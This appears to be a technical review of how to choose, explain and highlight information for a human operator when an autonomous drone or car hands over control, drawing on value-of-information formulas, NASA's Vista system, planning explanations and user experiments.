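So far, the wind icon alone has been enough to change the operator's action, but in the original drone problem the operator needs both the wind speed and the altitude. Let *p* be the operator's probability of strong wind. To the operator, climbing has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) and descending has an expected value of 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/3, so the operator climbs when *p* is lower and descends when it is higher.

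Now suppose that each icon takes 2 seconds to read, and that either one alone raises the operator's estimate from 0.2 to 0.3, but both together raise it to 0.9.

| Icons shown | Operator's probability | Action | EVRI | NEVRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind only | 0.3 | Climb | 0 | −10 |
| Altitude only | 0.3 | Climb | 0 | −10 |
| Both | 0.9 | Descend | 68 | 48 |

A system that scores the icons one by one would reject both, although together they could save the drone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) generalizes this effect by defining the marginal value of information as the value it adds to what a person already knows. This is higher than the value of the information by itself exactly when the information and the person's knowledge are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The marginal value can also be lower, since advice that helps a novice may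 add almost nothing for an expert who already knows it. A pilot who has watched the drone climb already knows the altitude and needs only the wind icon.

To be sure of finding such pairs, a system has to compare whole selections and pick the one with the highest NEVRI. The number of selections doubles with each extra item. Ten icons allow 1,024 selections, and a display for four drones with eight readings each allows more than four billion. Human memory limits can reduce the number the system has to compare. If the operator cannot use more than four items, the system has to compare only 385 selections for the ten icons and 41,448 for the four drones. It must still recalculate the probabilities for each selection within the time budget.

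### Shortcuts

Horvitz and Barry propose several ways to avoid the full search. One is to look for a minimal set of evidence, one that leads to the best action but would no longer do so if any item were removed. For the drone, this set is wind speed and altitude. This approach doesn't require estimating reading times, and the operator can ask for more data if necessary, but the set may take too long to read.

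Another shortcut is to group related readings into panels and decide whether to show each panel as a whole. The display always shows a core set of data and opens another panel when it would improve the operator's decision. Each part of the machine can have several panels, from a short summary to a full listing, and the display switches to a fuller one when the details matter. The panels keep their relative positions, so the operator knows where to look. Grouping also helps with the pairing problem if the designer has put wind and altitude in the same panel.

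The most cautious shortcut leaves everything on the screen and highlights the most valuable items. For each item, the system calculates how much worse the decision would be if only that item were hidden. It then highlights the top *n* items, where *n* can depend on the amount of data and the time available. This calculation does not establish whether highlighting helps people in practice.

This calculation finds the wind and altitude pair. Removing either icon makes the operator climb, so each scores 68. But if two instruments both report the strong wind and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero and neither lights up. Adding items one at a time to an empty display detects the value of duplicates but misses pairs like wind and altitude. If the full search takes too much computation, a designer could run both calculations or test all pairs. The ten icons have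 only 45 pairs, though testing pairs would miss three items that matter only in combination.

Horvitz and Barry also suggest using these measures to decide which data to send first over a slow link to someone far away. That would suit a drone's radio link.

### Vista at Mission Control

The method came out of Vista, a project that began in 1991. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe the project in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* as a joint effort by Rockwell's laboratory in Palo Alto, the Rockwell Space Operations Company and the propulsion section at Johnson Space Center. Vista was meant to help the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters from the ground.

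The Shuttle had two large engines for major manoeuvres, such as entering orbit, and many small thrusters for fine control. If something went wrong while a large engine was firing, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or feed the fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping before the Shuttle reached its target speed could mean ditching it in the ocean. The engineers made this choice from a crowded screen of pressures, temperatures and other values, some of which might have come from failed sensors.

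*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes the second version, Vista-II. The program collected readings from the Shuttle and classified each one, for example as low, normal or high. Whenever a classification changed, a Bayesian network recalculated the probability of every fault, including sensor faults. The program then multiplied these probabilities by a table of values for each combination of fault and action to rank four actions: continue, stop, or switch to one of two backup arrangements. The values came from a survey of all the flight controllers responsible for these engine firings and reflected their "gut feeling" about the right response. Controllers could select the context, such as whether the firing was critical, and the program changed the values to match.

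The same calculations controlled the panels. As long as every fault was unlikely, the program showed a short summary. When the probability of a fault passed a threshold, it showed the full list of faults instead. Controllers set this threshold with a slider and could override any automatic choice. A second slider set a probability above which the program stopped updating its diagnosis. Some faults are easy to identify at first but resemble other faults as their effects spread, so the first diagnosis could be the best one. However, freezing the diagnosis could also keep an early mistake on the screen.

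Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993, according to Horvitz and Barry. Its panels used simpler rules, such as the probability threshold, instead of the formulas in their paper. EVRI first appeared in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, where it was used to colour critical readings. As of 1995, NASA had not yet certified that prototype for flight. Vista-II's years of service are therefore evidence that such a system can run on live data in a control room, but they provide little evidence about EVRI.

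Neither account establishes that Vista led to better decisions. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no controlled comparison of decisions made with and without the system. Barry and colleagues say the model's numbers worked extremely well in rigorous tests, which concerns the diagnoses and recommendations more than the people using them.

### Later tests and learned versions

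Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) applied the same reasoning to office messages. Their program estimated the value of alerting someone to a message now instead of letting them find it later. It reduced this value if the person might miss the alert or if a small device could show only part of the message, and then subtracted the disruption the alert would cause. The program held back messages with a negative result. It could also delay a message until a good moment, up to a deadline set for that message.

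*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much a decision could improve if a person made full use of information that an AI model has and the person lacks. In an online experiment, people's decisions improved more with a model that had more of this complementary information. The measure is an upper limit on improvement however people reason, so it can show that an item is useless but cannot guarantee that anyone will benefit from it.

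Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, do without a model of faults and actions. They collect decisions on the same cases from people who had a piece of supporting information and from people who did not, and train software to predict the error rate in each group. The value of the information in a case *x* is

*VoI*(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the expected error without the information and *r*₁ the expected error with it. This is close to EVDI, with real behaviour in place of the trainers' models. If a budget allows the system to help in only some of the cases, the best policy is to pick those with the highest value, and to leave part of the budget unused if the remaining values are negative.

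The information in their tests was a prediction by another program. In recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79 per cent of the time without the prediction and 76 per cent when they always had it. When the learned policy could show it in only 30 per cent of cases, accuracy was about 81 per cent. For noisy photographs, the prediction usually helped. Accuracy was 77 per cent without it, 85 per cent with it in every case and 86 per cent under the learned policy at its best. A simpler policy of showing the prediction in the hardest cases did worse when it could be shown in only a few, because the prediction doesn't help in every hard case.

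Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people in total, comparing the learned policy with letting people request the information themselves. The policy gave better results for photographs (80 against 77 per cent correct), but the results for emails did not differ significantly. In the email task, people followed the prediction in 85 per cent of cases when it appeared unasked and 96 per cent when they had requested it. This difference could matter for take-over requests, because the operator has not asked for anything that appears on the screen.

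These results are the most direct evidence so far that showing less can lead to better decisions, but the conditions were quite different from an emergency. The budget limited the number of cases, not the seconds available. The policy also decided only whether to show a fixed block of information, so it could not have chosen wind and altitude from among ten icons.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, do choose individual icons, for a person watching four drones with eight readings each. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In place of a real person, a model of human gaze predicts which icon the operator will look at next, and the simulated operator then knows that reading. The reward for each step is

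*R* = − Σ *w* × |actual value − believed value| − 500 × (number of highlights)

where the sum covers all 32 readings and *w* is the importance of a reading. Whether a rotor works has a weight of 100, and the distance to the destination has a weight of 1. A wrong belief about a rotor costs 100 points per step, so one step of highlighting pays off only if it saves the operator more than five steps of being wrong.

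In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous wind just as a failed rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor icon. The simulated operator looked at the wind first and then at the rotor. The software then switched the highlight off because the operator knew both facts. In other cases, the software failed to highlight something important. Klößner and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the software with real users.

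Their reward also differs from EVRI because it is higher for correct beliefs, weighted by importance, whether or not those beliefs change the operator's action. A display trained this way could highlight a failed rotor that the operator can do nothing about.

### What suffices for the machine itself

In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) uses logic instead of expected values to examine what an autonomous system itself needs to know and perceive to achieve its mission goals. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must know whether anyone wants to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. The number of pedestrians becomes relevant if the car also has the goal of saving time, because a large group might make a detour worthwhile.

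Rakow assumes that engineers have a model of the system's environment and a prioritised list of goals. The system has built-in knowledge, a set of observations it can make and a set of beliefs it can hold. The method treats a manoeuvre as a game between the system and its environment. It first determines how many of the goals, from the most important down, a system could guarantee if it knew the true state of the world. It then checks whether a system that acts on its own beliefs could guarantee as many. If so, the combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is sufficient. A sufficient combination is weakly relevant if no smaller one would suffice.

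There may be several minimal sets of observations. In one of Rakow's examples, a car must calculate its average acceleration and can observe its position, its speed and the time. Because its position readings are unreliable in rain, speed and time are the only minimal set. If the car knows that it will not rain, position and time are also enough. Knowledge can thus replace an observation, for a machine as for a trained pilot. Rakow calls a set of observations relevant in the full sense only if it has no alternative.

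Her definition resembles Horvitz and Barry's minimal sets, since both remove items until removing more would make the result worse. But hers has to work for every situation in the world model and is meant for the design stage, when engineers choose sensors, whereas theirs selects from the data available at one moment. Rakow's definition also doesn't account for reading time or a human reader's mistakes. It even permits false beliefs, as long as they lead to the right actions. In one example, a car is always wrong about another car's colour but drives as well as if it knew the truth. An operator with a similar false belief would be in trouble as soon as the situation departed from the model. For take-over displays, the method is better suited to deciding which readings the system must have available than which of them a person should see.

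### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What designers must supply | How it treats reading time |
|---|---|---|
| EVRI | Possible states with probabilities, the available actions, and a value for each outcome | Ignores it |
| NEVRI | The same, with reading times and the loss from delay | Subtracts the loss |
| EVDI | The same as NEVRI, with a prediction of how the operator will act | Subtracts the loss |
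| Giacchetta and colleagues | Recorded decisions with and without the information, and the correct answers | Limits the number of cases |
| Klößner and colleagues | A simulation of the drones, a model of gaze, and weights for readings and highlights | Charges a fixed cost per highlight |
| Rakow | A model of the world, ranked goals, built-in knowledge, and the possible observations and beliefs | Ignores it |

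The learned methods need fewer expert judgements, but they need many examples, and emergencies are rare. Horvitz and Barry's formulas can handle a rare combination of faults without any record of it, if the network contains those faults and someone has assigned values to the outcomes. All three formulas also assume that the system can rank the available actions, which is doubtful when it has just failed to find a safe one.

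The values assigned to outcomes need as much care as the probabilities. In the drone example, an unnecessary descent was worth 60 points. If the mission's planners cared less about the lost time and raised that to 90, the operator would switch to descending at a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/3. An operator who put the chance of strong wind at 0.2 would then descend without seeing the wind icon, so the icon's EVRI would fall from 68 to zero even though neither the wind nor the sensor reading had changed.

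## What can the system usefully show when it has no safe plan?

EVRI and its variants require the system to rank the operator's possible actions reliably. A system that could do that could usually carry out the best action itself, without a take-over request. When the system can't rank the actions reliably, designers have to work out what the software can still calculate.

It can often still test whether an item would change the decision, even if nobody can say exactly how good each outcome is. In the earlier drone example, an unnecessary descent was worth 60 points. Suppose nobody knows the right figure, and call it *d*. Climbing and descending then look equally good when the operator's probability of strong wind is

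*p* = (100 − *d*) / (180 − *d*)

An operator who puts that probability at 0.2 climbs if *d* is below 80 and descends if it is above. After seeing the wind icon, the operator puts the probability at 0.9 and descends for any *d*. The icon therefore corrects the decision when *d* is below 80 and only adds reading time when *d* is above 80. The system can choose to show it without determining the value of a descent.

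A failed search for a plan can also produce useful information, such as the rule each rejected plan broke or the unfinished plan that got furthest. Which of these helps depends on why the search failed.

### Four reasons for having no safe plan

The division into four cases is this reference's own, and the figures in the drone examples are invented.

When every option breaks a safety constraint, the operator gains most from seeing which constraints conflict. Suppose the drone must stay at least 30 metres from the ground, avoid wind above 12 metres per second and land with at least 20 per cent of its battery. Climbing over the mountain breaks the wind limit. Descending and flying round it takes longer, so the drone would land with 12 per cent. Flying straight on keeps within the wind and battery limits but hits the mountain. Software that may not break any constraint finds no plan, but a trained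 pilot knows that the battery reserve is a margin and that the drone can still land with 12 per cent.

Sometimes the planner runs out of time even though a safe plan may exist. The display is then most useful if it shows the best partial plan and the point where it stops. For example, the planner may have checked the first six seconds of a descent and found no obstacles, but not yet found a route from there. If the display shows the six-second limit, the operator can start the descent and use that time to look for a way on while the software keeps searching. Without the limit, the operator may mistake the partial plan for a complete one. Giving the wind as the reason would be misleading here, since the immediate cause is a slow calculation.

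In other situations the software's model doesn't fit the world, or its sensors disagree. Suppose one wind sensor reads 4 metres per second and another reads 19. Their average is 11.5, just within the limit, but neither sensor measured it. The display should give both readings and add that the drone is tilting for no known reason. It shouldn't name a single cause, because the model that would supply one has just failed to account for the evidence. The operator may see trees bending in the camera picture and believe the higher reading.

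Bengler and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a self-driving car kept changing its classification of a cyclist. They propose basing the operator's information on a virtual twin, a simulation of the surroundings that runs alongside the machine and uses redundant sensors. The twin can show the operator what is there even when the machine cannot plan a safe course through it. This should help when one sensor has failed, but it would help much less if the twin shared the planner's wrong assumptions about the world.

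In the last case, a person should choose between two harms. The drone is losing power and can either come down in a lake, where it will be lost, or try to reach a car park, where there is a 1 in 200 chance of hitting someone. The software may have calculated both outcomes correctly, but its owner has not authorised it to weigh the loss of a drone against a risk to a bystander. The operator needs to see the options and the likely consequences of each, but not most of the readings behind them. Whether the display should also recommend an option is a separate question.

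These cases call for different displays, so a wrong diagnosis can itself cause harm. A list of options looks authoritative, which would be dangerous if the sensors behind it disagreed. Bengler and colleagues similarly suggest that, under severe time pressure, the machine should present just the available actions, but only if it has a deep and reliable understanding of the situation. Otherwise, they recommend cutting the information to what the operator needs to form a plan, or at least highlighting the important parts.

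### Finding the constraints that conflict

Researchers in automated planning can explain why a task has no solution by identifying a minimal unsolvable subset. This is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if any one of them is dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match conflict because both are in the evening. Shopping is not part of the conflict, so an explanation can leave it out.

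Software can find such a set by removing one goal at a time and running the planner again. Without shopping, the parent's afternoon is still impossible, so shopping stays out. Without dinner, the rest is possible, so dinner goes back in, and the same happens with the match. The goals that remain are the ones in conflict. The procedure needs one planner run per goal, so if each run takes half a second, an operator with ten goals waits five seconds before seeing anything.

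The drone's three constraints form a single conflict, since the drone can satisfy any two of them but not all three. To resolve it, the operator has to give up one. Fouilhé and colleagues use the term minimal correction set for a set of goals whose removal makes the task solvable, when removing only some of them would not be enough. Each correction set must contain at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose the drone should also film a lake, and cannot do that and keep its battery reserve:

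| | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Ground clearance, wind limit, battery reserve |
| Conflict | Battery reserve, filming |
| Correction | Give up the battery reserve |
| Correction | Give up the wind limit and filming |
| Correction | Give up ground clearance and filming |

Giving up the battery reserve resolves both conflicts. The last correction is logically valid but means flying into the mountain, so a designer should mark ground clearance as a constraint that nobody may give up. That leaves the operator two corrections to compare.

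The lists can be very long. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, the main task had 19 goals, which produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. At one second each, reading the conflicts alone would take almost four minutes. The 131 participants were members of the public and had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals. Some chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates, while the others could type their own questions to an interface based on language models. The two groups' average scores, 20.5 and 20.8 out of 27, were not significantly different, and only about one participant in seven found the best combination. The experiment had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations of conflicts helped.

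Half of the conversations with the language-model interface continued past the first question and answer. A take-over request with a ten-second budget leaves no time for follow-up questions, so the system has to choose one conflict or one correction to show. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests explaining the latest change that made the task unsolvable when a user revises it in steps. This would also suit the drone. If there was a route over the mountain a minute ago and the wind has risen since, the message should be about the wind.

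Another method simplifies the model until the planner can find a plan. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) gives an example in which a task is impossible with rocks in the way but possible when the rocks are removed from the model, so the rocks explain the failure. The drone's planner would remove the wind from its model, find that it could climb over the mountain, and report the wind as the obstacle. The method can also explain why a user's suggestion fails, by treating the suggestion as an extra constraint. The drone operator is likely to think of climbing first, so the system could prepare the reason against climbing before the operator tries it.

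A correction set is easier to act on than most explanations of automated systems because it names what the operator can give up. *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jha, 2021) reviewed 120 articles and found that explanations often ignored the machine's surroundings, were hard to understand and gave users little to act on. Jha also noted that heatmaps, which colour the inputs that most influenced a decision, represent changes over time poorly. A correction set is still only as good as its list of constraints, and it cannot reveal one that the designers left out.

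### From sensor readings to a stated reason

The system still has to turn a conflict between constraints into a message for the operator. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) presents an architecture for this and illustrates it with an automated car. The architecture has a planner, a reasoning component, a language generator and an interface that takes account of each driver's experience and workload.

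The planner uses a simplified model with features such as the car's position and speed, and actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. It simulates where the car's current decisions will lead. If they lead to a critical situation, it looks for an alternative, which may make the handover unnecessary.

The reasoning component identifies which simulated situations are critical. It uses description logic, a family of formal languages in which experts define concepts and software draws conclusions from the definitions. Experts write queries that describe dangerous patterns on the road, and the component checks the sequence of future states for them. It then returns a criticality level to the planner, based on the number and severity of the patterns it finds. The language generator selects the content of the message, arranges it in sentences and chooses the words. Another program estimates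 how much information the message packs into its length, to avoid overloading the driver.

In the drone example, the planner would simulate the climb, and the logic would find that, several seconds ahead, the wind exceeds the limit close to the ground. The message might then be "Too windy to climb". Because the planner looks ahead, it can also send the request earlier. The architecture works well for conflicts between known constraints but helps much less when the situation lies outside the model, because the planner and the logic both depend on what experts wrote down beforehand.

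Wiehr and colleagues proposed a driving-simulator study but reported no results in that paper. Drivers busy with another task would receive a beep alone, a beep after an earlier request, a beep followed by an explanation, or all three signals. The planned hazards included a truck with an unsecured load and a slow driver who brakes suddenly. A later simulator study by Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), found that 23 participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the classical handover. This preference does not establish that the planner and the logic would find the right reason, or that drivers who know the reason steer more safely.

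Chang, Kovtunova and colleagues (2022) tested turning drone sensor readings into words in *Logic-Guided Message Generation from Raw Real-Time Sensor Data*, which Gundappa and colleagues cite. They collected 316 ten-second clips from drone flights and a simulator, covering eight kinds of environment, and annotated each clip by hand with the data a drone's sensors might have recorded. Experts then wrote 55 logical rules, for example that fog is a form of low visibility and that a drone near an object in low visibility risks physical damage.

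When the rules find a risk, the method traces which readings led to that conclusion and discards the others. In one clip, a drone with a damaged frame is flying indoors at a height of 20 metres, with a toy car in its path half a metre away. The trace gives two separate reasons for a handover:

(altitude 20 m *and* frame damaged) *or* (toy car in path *and* distance 0.5 m)

The "or" means that each reason is enough on its own, so avoiding the toy car would not make the drone safe. Altitude appears in the result only because it establishes that the drone is in the air. The reduction was large in most environments:

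| Environment | Average values in the record | Average values after tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 168.9 | 3.3 |
| Urban | 74.9 | 2.1 |
| Factory | 34.0 | 1.7 |
| Desert | 12.6 | 3.2 |

An average of two or three values is within the three or four items an operator can hold in mind, but those values may not help the operator decide what to do. The trace identifies what makes the situation dangerous, and a damaged frame may be dangerous without affecting whether the operator should turn left or right.

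Putting the result into words was less successful, as the logic improved the wording much more than the accuracy. Chang and colleagues trained a language model to write messages from the traced values and compared it with the same model trained on the full records. On a standard score for similarity to messages written by people, the traced values averaged about 63 out of 100 over the eight environments, compared with about 43 for the full records. Three people checked 100 messages for mistakes. In environments used in training, the messages based on traced values left out 39 facts and contained 44 false ones, compared with 45 and 51 for the full records. Messages written by people had no such errors.

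An invented or missing fact in a take-over message could be fatal, and an operator with only a few seconds cannot check the message. A safer design would attach a fixed, tested phrase or icon to each fact in the logical result, so the language model could not invent anything. Fixed phrases are less flexible, but trained operators benefit from familiar wording. The prototype does not show how fast the reasoning would run in flight. Its rules and queries never changed, so Chang and colleagues programmed them directly instead of using a general reasoning program. They did not test the messages on pilots.

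Tabrez and Luebbers (2020), in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed explaining failures of the car itself. Their software would identify and label the ways the car fails, then tell the driver which one applies instead of giving a generic alarm. This could help when the driving software is at fault and the road is clear. They, too, proposed simulator studies to find out which form of explanation works best.

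### Displays for problems nobody foresaw

All the methods so far require someone to define the constraint, the danger or the failure in advance. Ecological interface design, a framework by Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, is meant to help operators with problems the designer did not foresee. The display shows the physical limits within which the machine works and how its parts serve its purpose, so the operator can reason about the machine without depending on the software's diagnosis.

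Bengler and colleagues describe the five levels of this hierarchy. The top level is the purpose, which for the drone is to carry a camera across the mountain. The second level contains the physical laws that make this possible, such as the balance between lift and weight. The third contains general functions such as propulsion, the fourth contains the components that perform them, and the fifth describes each component's physical form. Each level is the means of achieving the one above it. A fault often shows first as a purpose that the machine no longer fulfils, and the operator can trace the broken links down to the part responsible.

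Suppose ice forms on a drone's rotor blades, and the display has no icon for ice. The rotors draw full power, but the drone sinks. A display that plots lift against power shows less lift than that power usually produces. The operator follows the link from lift to propulsion and then to the rotors, and sees that all the motors are turning at full speed. This rules out a failed motor and makes the blades the likely problem. An operator who knows that the air is damp and below freezing could then suspect ice and descend into warmer air. A message generator with no rule for ice could at best have reported that the drone was losing height.

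The objection to such displays is that they take time to learn and read. Following the hierarchy through five levels at one second per level takes 5 seconds. Adding 1.5 seconds for noticing, 4 for deciding and 1 for acting brings the total to 11.5 of the 13 seconds in the drone's time budget. If the operator first looks at two wrong items, the total rises to 13.5 seconds, which exceeds the budget. Bengler and colleagues recommend the full hierarchy for knowledge-based processing, the slowest and most demanding kind. Defenders can reply that an operator who already knows the display may recognise a broken relation at a glance and skip much of the search.

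Coury and Boulette's experiment offers indirect evidence on both sides. Their polygon, like an ecological display, combined several values in one shape, and its advantage under the shortest time limit supports the reply about recognition. But the students had practised beforehand, and the polygon did worse in ambiguous cases, which are quite likely when a machine has no safe plan. The polygon also didn't show links between purpose and components, so the experiment did not test whether people can use a display to solve a problem they have never met.

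Bengler and colleagues do not report testing their guidelines. On present evidence, the full hierarchy is better suited to a power grid or a ship's bridge, where the operator may have minutes, than to a drone seconds from hitting a mountain. A drone display could still use one element of the hierarchy by showing a single physical limit, such as the highest altitude at which the rotors can hold the drone steady in the current wind.

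### Stating uncertainty and the limits of competence

When planning fails, the system should show whether it has proved that no safe plan exists ("no safe route") or has merely not found one ("no route found yet"). An operator who reads "no safe route" may accept a serious harm instead of looking for a better option. The system should therefore use that wording only after completing its search, and even then the conclusion holds only within its model. The operator may have options that the model does not contain, such as asking air traffic control to clear the airspace.

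Bengler and colleagues cite case studies in which operators dealing with sensor values often needed to know how certain those values were. Since each added figure takes time to read, the system should show uncertainty mainly where it could change the action. In the original drone example, with *d* at 60, the operator should descend if the probability of strong wind is above 1/3. If the estimated range is 70 to 95 per cent, all of it is above 1/3, so the system need only show "strong wind". If the range is 20 to 60 per cent, it includes 1/3, and the operator needs to know that the evidence does not settle whether to descend. If the software cannot rank the actions, it cannot calculate this threshold either, so it is safer to show the range.

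A confidence figure can be wrong. Bengler and colleagues point out that a system cannot directly observe the health of its own sensors, so an undetected fault can distort its understanding of its surroundings. Two wind sensors behind the same ice-covered opening would give matching false readings, and the software would report high confidence in them. Comparing different kinds of evidence gives some protection. For example, the wind reading can be checked against the drone's tilt and its drift over the ground, which both depend on the wind but don't come from a wind sensor.

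Designers increasingly treat telling the operator that the system has no answer as a separate function. As an example of decision support, Mavridou and colleagues describe an aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and notifies the person when it has too little data to make a recommendation. Without that notice, an operator who sees an empty recommendation field cannot tell whether nothing needs doing or the software has no answer. The notice is more useful if it names the missing information. An operator who reads "No recommendation: wind sensors disagree" knows to check the camera picture, whereas "low confidence" causes unease without indicating what to check.

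The layer that turns results into sentences needs its own estimate of reliability. When Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from their experiment, the language model had correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. After a mistake, the user usually had to ask one more question. The researchers did not measure how accurately the system worded its answers. A sentence could therefore misstate a result the planner was certain of, so a confidence figure for the diagnosis should not appear to cover the sentence too. Neither this experiment nor the requirement that Mavridou and colleagues describe establishes how an operator responds to "no recommendation" with ten seconds left. A pilot might turn to the camera picture at once, or might lose two of those seconds wondering what the notice means. Designers need a timed test to find out which is more likely.

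## How should the decisive items be made to stand out?

Once the system has chosen what the operator needs, for example by ranking the readings by EVRI, the operator still has to see those items before the others. On the drone's display, a designer can highlight the two icons that explain the trouble and leave the other eight visible, or suppress the eight by withholding or delaying them. If the system picks the wrong two, highlighting still lets the operator look at the rest, though perhaps too late, while suppression leaves the operator with only the wrong two.

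### Why a single yellow icon stands out

People quickly find a unique colour even on a crowded display. Anne Treisman's theory, which Pashler (1987) describes, is that people register simple features such as colour across the whole scene at once, but must attend to one location at a time to combine features, such as a colour and a shape. Movement is also a simple feature, so a flashing icon stands out on a still display, but less so over a moving camera image.

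The advantage fades as the designer marks more items, because the operator then has to read the marked ones one by one. Suppose exactly one icon is decisive, and the operator reads the marked icons first, in random order, and then the others. If the display has *n* icons, *m* of them marked, and *v* is the probability that the decisive icon is among the marked ones, the operator reads on average

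*v* × (*m* + 1) / 2 + (1 − *v*) × (*m* + (*n* − *m* + 1) / 2)

icons before finding it. For example, the system might give one icon a 40 per cent chance of being decisive, another 20 per cent and another 10 per cent, with the remaining seven sharing the last 30 per cent equally. It marks the likeliest icons first.

| Icons marked | Chance that the decisive icon is marked | Icons read on average |
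|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 5.5 |

On a display of ten icons, marking two or three works best, and marking all ten is no better than marking none. In *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989) studied the same problem for office workers searching long lists, asking which set of options to highlight to make the average search shortest.

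*Highlighting in Alphanumeric Displays* (1989) found that people searched single-colour screens significantly faster when items were highlighted with reversed text, where the letters and background swap shades, than with brighter text. Addleman and Störmer (2026), in *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, note that people also find a target much faster if they know it is probably red, while knowing the colour of the other items helps less. Operators should therefore learn in training that yellow means "read this first".

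Researchers disagree about whether an unusual colour attracts attention by itself. Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003), in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, cite experiments in which an irrelevant item of a different colour slowed people who were trying to ignore it, and others in which it did not. In their own experiment, eight students searched a cockpit traffic display for the one aircraft out of nine that was on a collision course, or for the one at an even-numbered flight level. About half of the symbols were brighter, but brightness was unrelated to which aircraft was the target and did not affect search times. This fits the claim in the title of Theeuwes (1989), *Conspicuity is task dependent*.

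The students found targets fastest near the centre of the display, and in the collision task average times differed by more than a second between regions. An icon in the margin may therefore need a stronger mark than one near the centre.

### Highlights and speech in the drone experiment

Gundappa and colleagues recruited 400 untrained adults online. Each person watched ten of 20 simulated emergencies with one of five versions of the take-over request, with 80 people per version. Each emergency combined two different kinds of problem, such as a damaged propeller and a tower in the way. The researchers based the emergencies on a survey of ten drone users. Before starting, participants learned the icons and some simple rules, such as that wind is stronger higher up and fog is thicker near the ground.

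In each video the drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds before a beep announced the request, which lasted 10 seconds. Participants then had up to 7 seconds to choose one of six actions: go up, down, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. At least one action was right and at least one was wrong. The five versions were:

- a beep at the start and another at the end, with all icons visible but none highlighted
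- a beep, with the relevant icons highlighted in yellow
- the same beep and highlights, with the reason spoken in full sentences
- the same beep and highlights, with the reason spoken in fragments
- a beep and full sentences, with each icon turning yellow only when the voice mentioned it

The main comparison was between the first three.

| Version | Correct, all 20 emergencies | Correct, 13 selected emergencies |
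|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.74% | 48.74% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.32% | 56.86% |
| Highlighted icons and sentences | 57.32% | 67.63% |

Gundappa and colleagues selected the 13 emergencies after inspecting the results. They dropped five in which participants noticed the fault but reacted wrongly, and two with unclear landing options. They argued that accuracy in those seven cases did not measure what they wanted to test, which was whether the request drew attention to the right facts. The full set is more relevant to a designer who cares about the operator's action. In the full set, speech and highlighting together raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 19 in the selected set. The statistical tests cover only the selected set, where highlighting with speech did significantly better than either simpler version.

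The paper gives the same baseline, 48.74 per cent, for both sets. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely. If the figure is right for both, and each emergency received about the same number of answers, accuracy in the seven dropped emergencies would have been 49 per cent with beeps only, 41 per cent with highlighted icons and 38 per cent with speech as well. The more informative requests would then have made decisions worse in those cases.

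Participants took about 3 seconds to choose in all three versions. Those who heard sentences were more confident that they had recognised the critical situation than those who heard only beeps, but they did not find the solution significantly more obvious. No version used speech without highlighting, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from speech alone.

Participants who heard speech fragments, which took 2.1 seconds instead of 3.2, were no faster and slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.068). Fragments had little chance to save time, because participants could not act until a fixed 10 seconds had passed, and both forms ended well before then. The 1.1-second difference might matter more with only 5 seconds available.

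Lighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not help either. This comparison used 12 emergencies because a setup mistake had left another without data. Accuracy was lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.142). The paper's abstract reports that response times increased, but the test in the results was not significant (*p* = 0.063). Gundappa and colleagues suggest that the delayed highlights gave people less time to look, and that imposing an order may have interfered with what they wanted to check first. Without better evidence, it is simpler to light the icons at once and leave them lit.

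### Marking the cause but not the remedy

In five of the experiment's emergencies, people noticed the fault but reacted wrongly. The drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and it could not land where it was. Many participants saw the damage and chose to land, although one of the ten icons showed that landing was impossible. The system neither highlighted that icon nor mentioned it in speech, because it was not part of what had caused the request.

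Landing is a sensible response to a damaged propeller, so drawing attention to the damage made the landing icon decisive. Once the participant thought of landing, that icon was the only reading that could prevent the mistake. A system that highlights only the causes of a problem will miss such readings. The system should also consider which action the highlighted facts are likely to suggest, and highlight any reading that rules that action out. For the damaged drone, this means highlighting one more icon. Gundappa and colleagues likewise propose studying highlights for icons that are relevant to the next possible actions.

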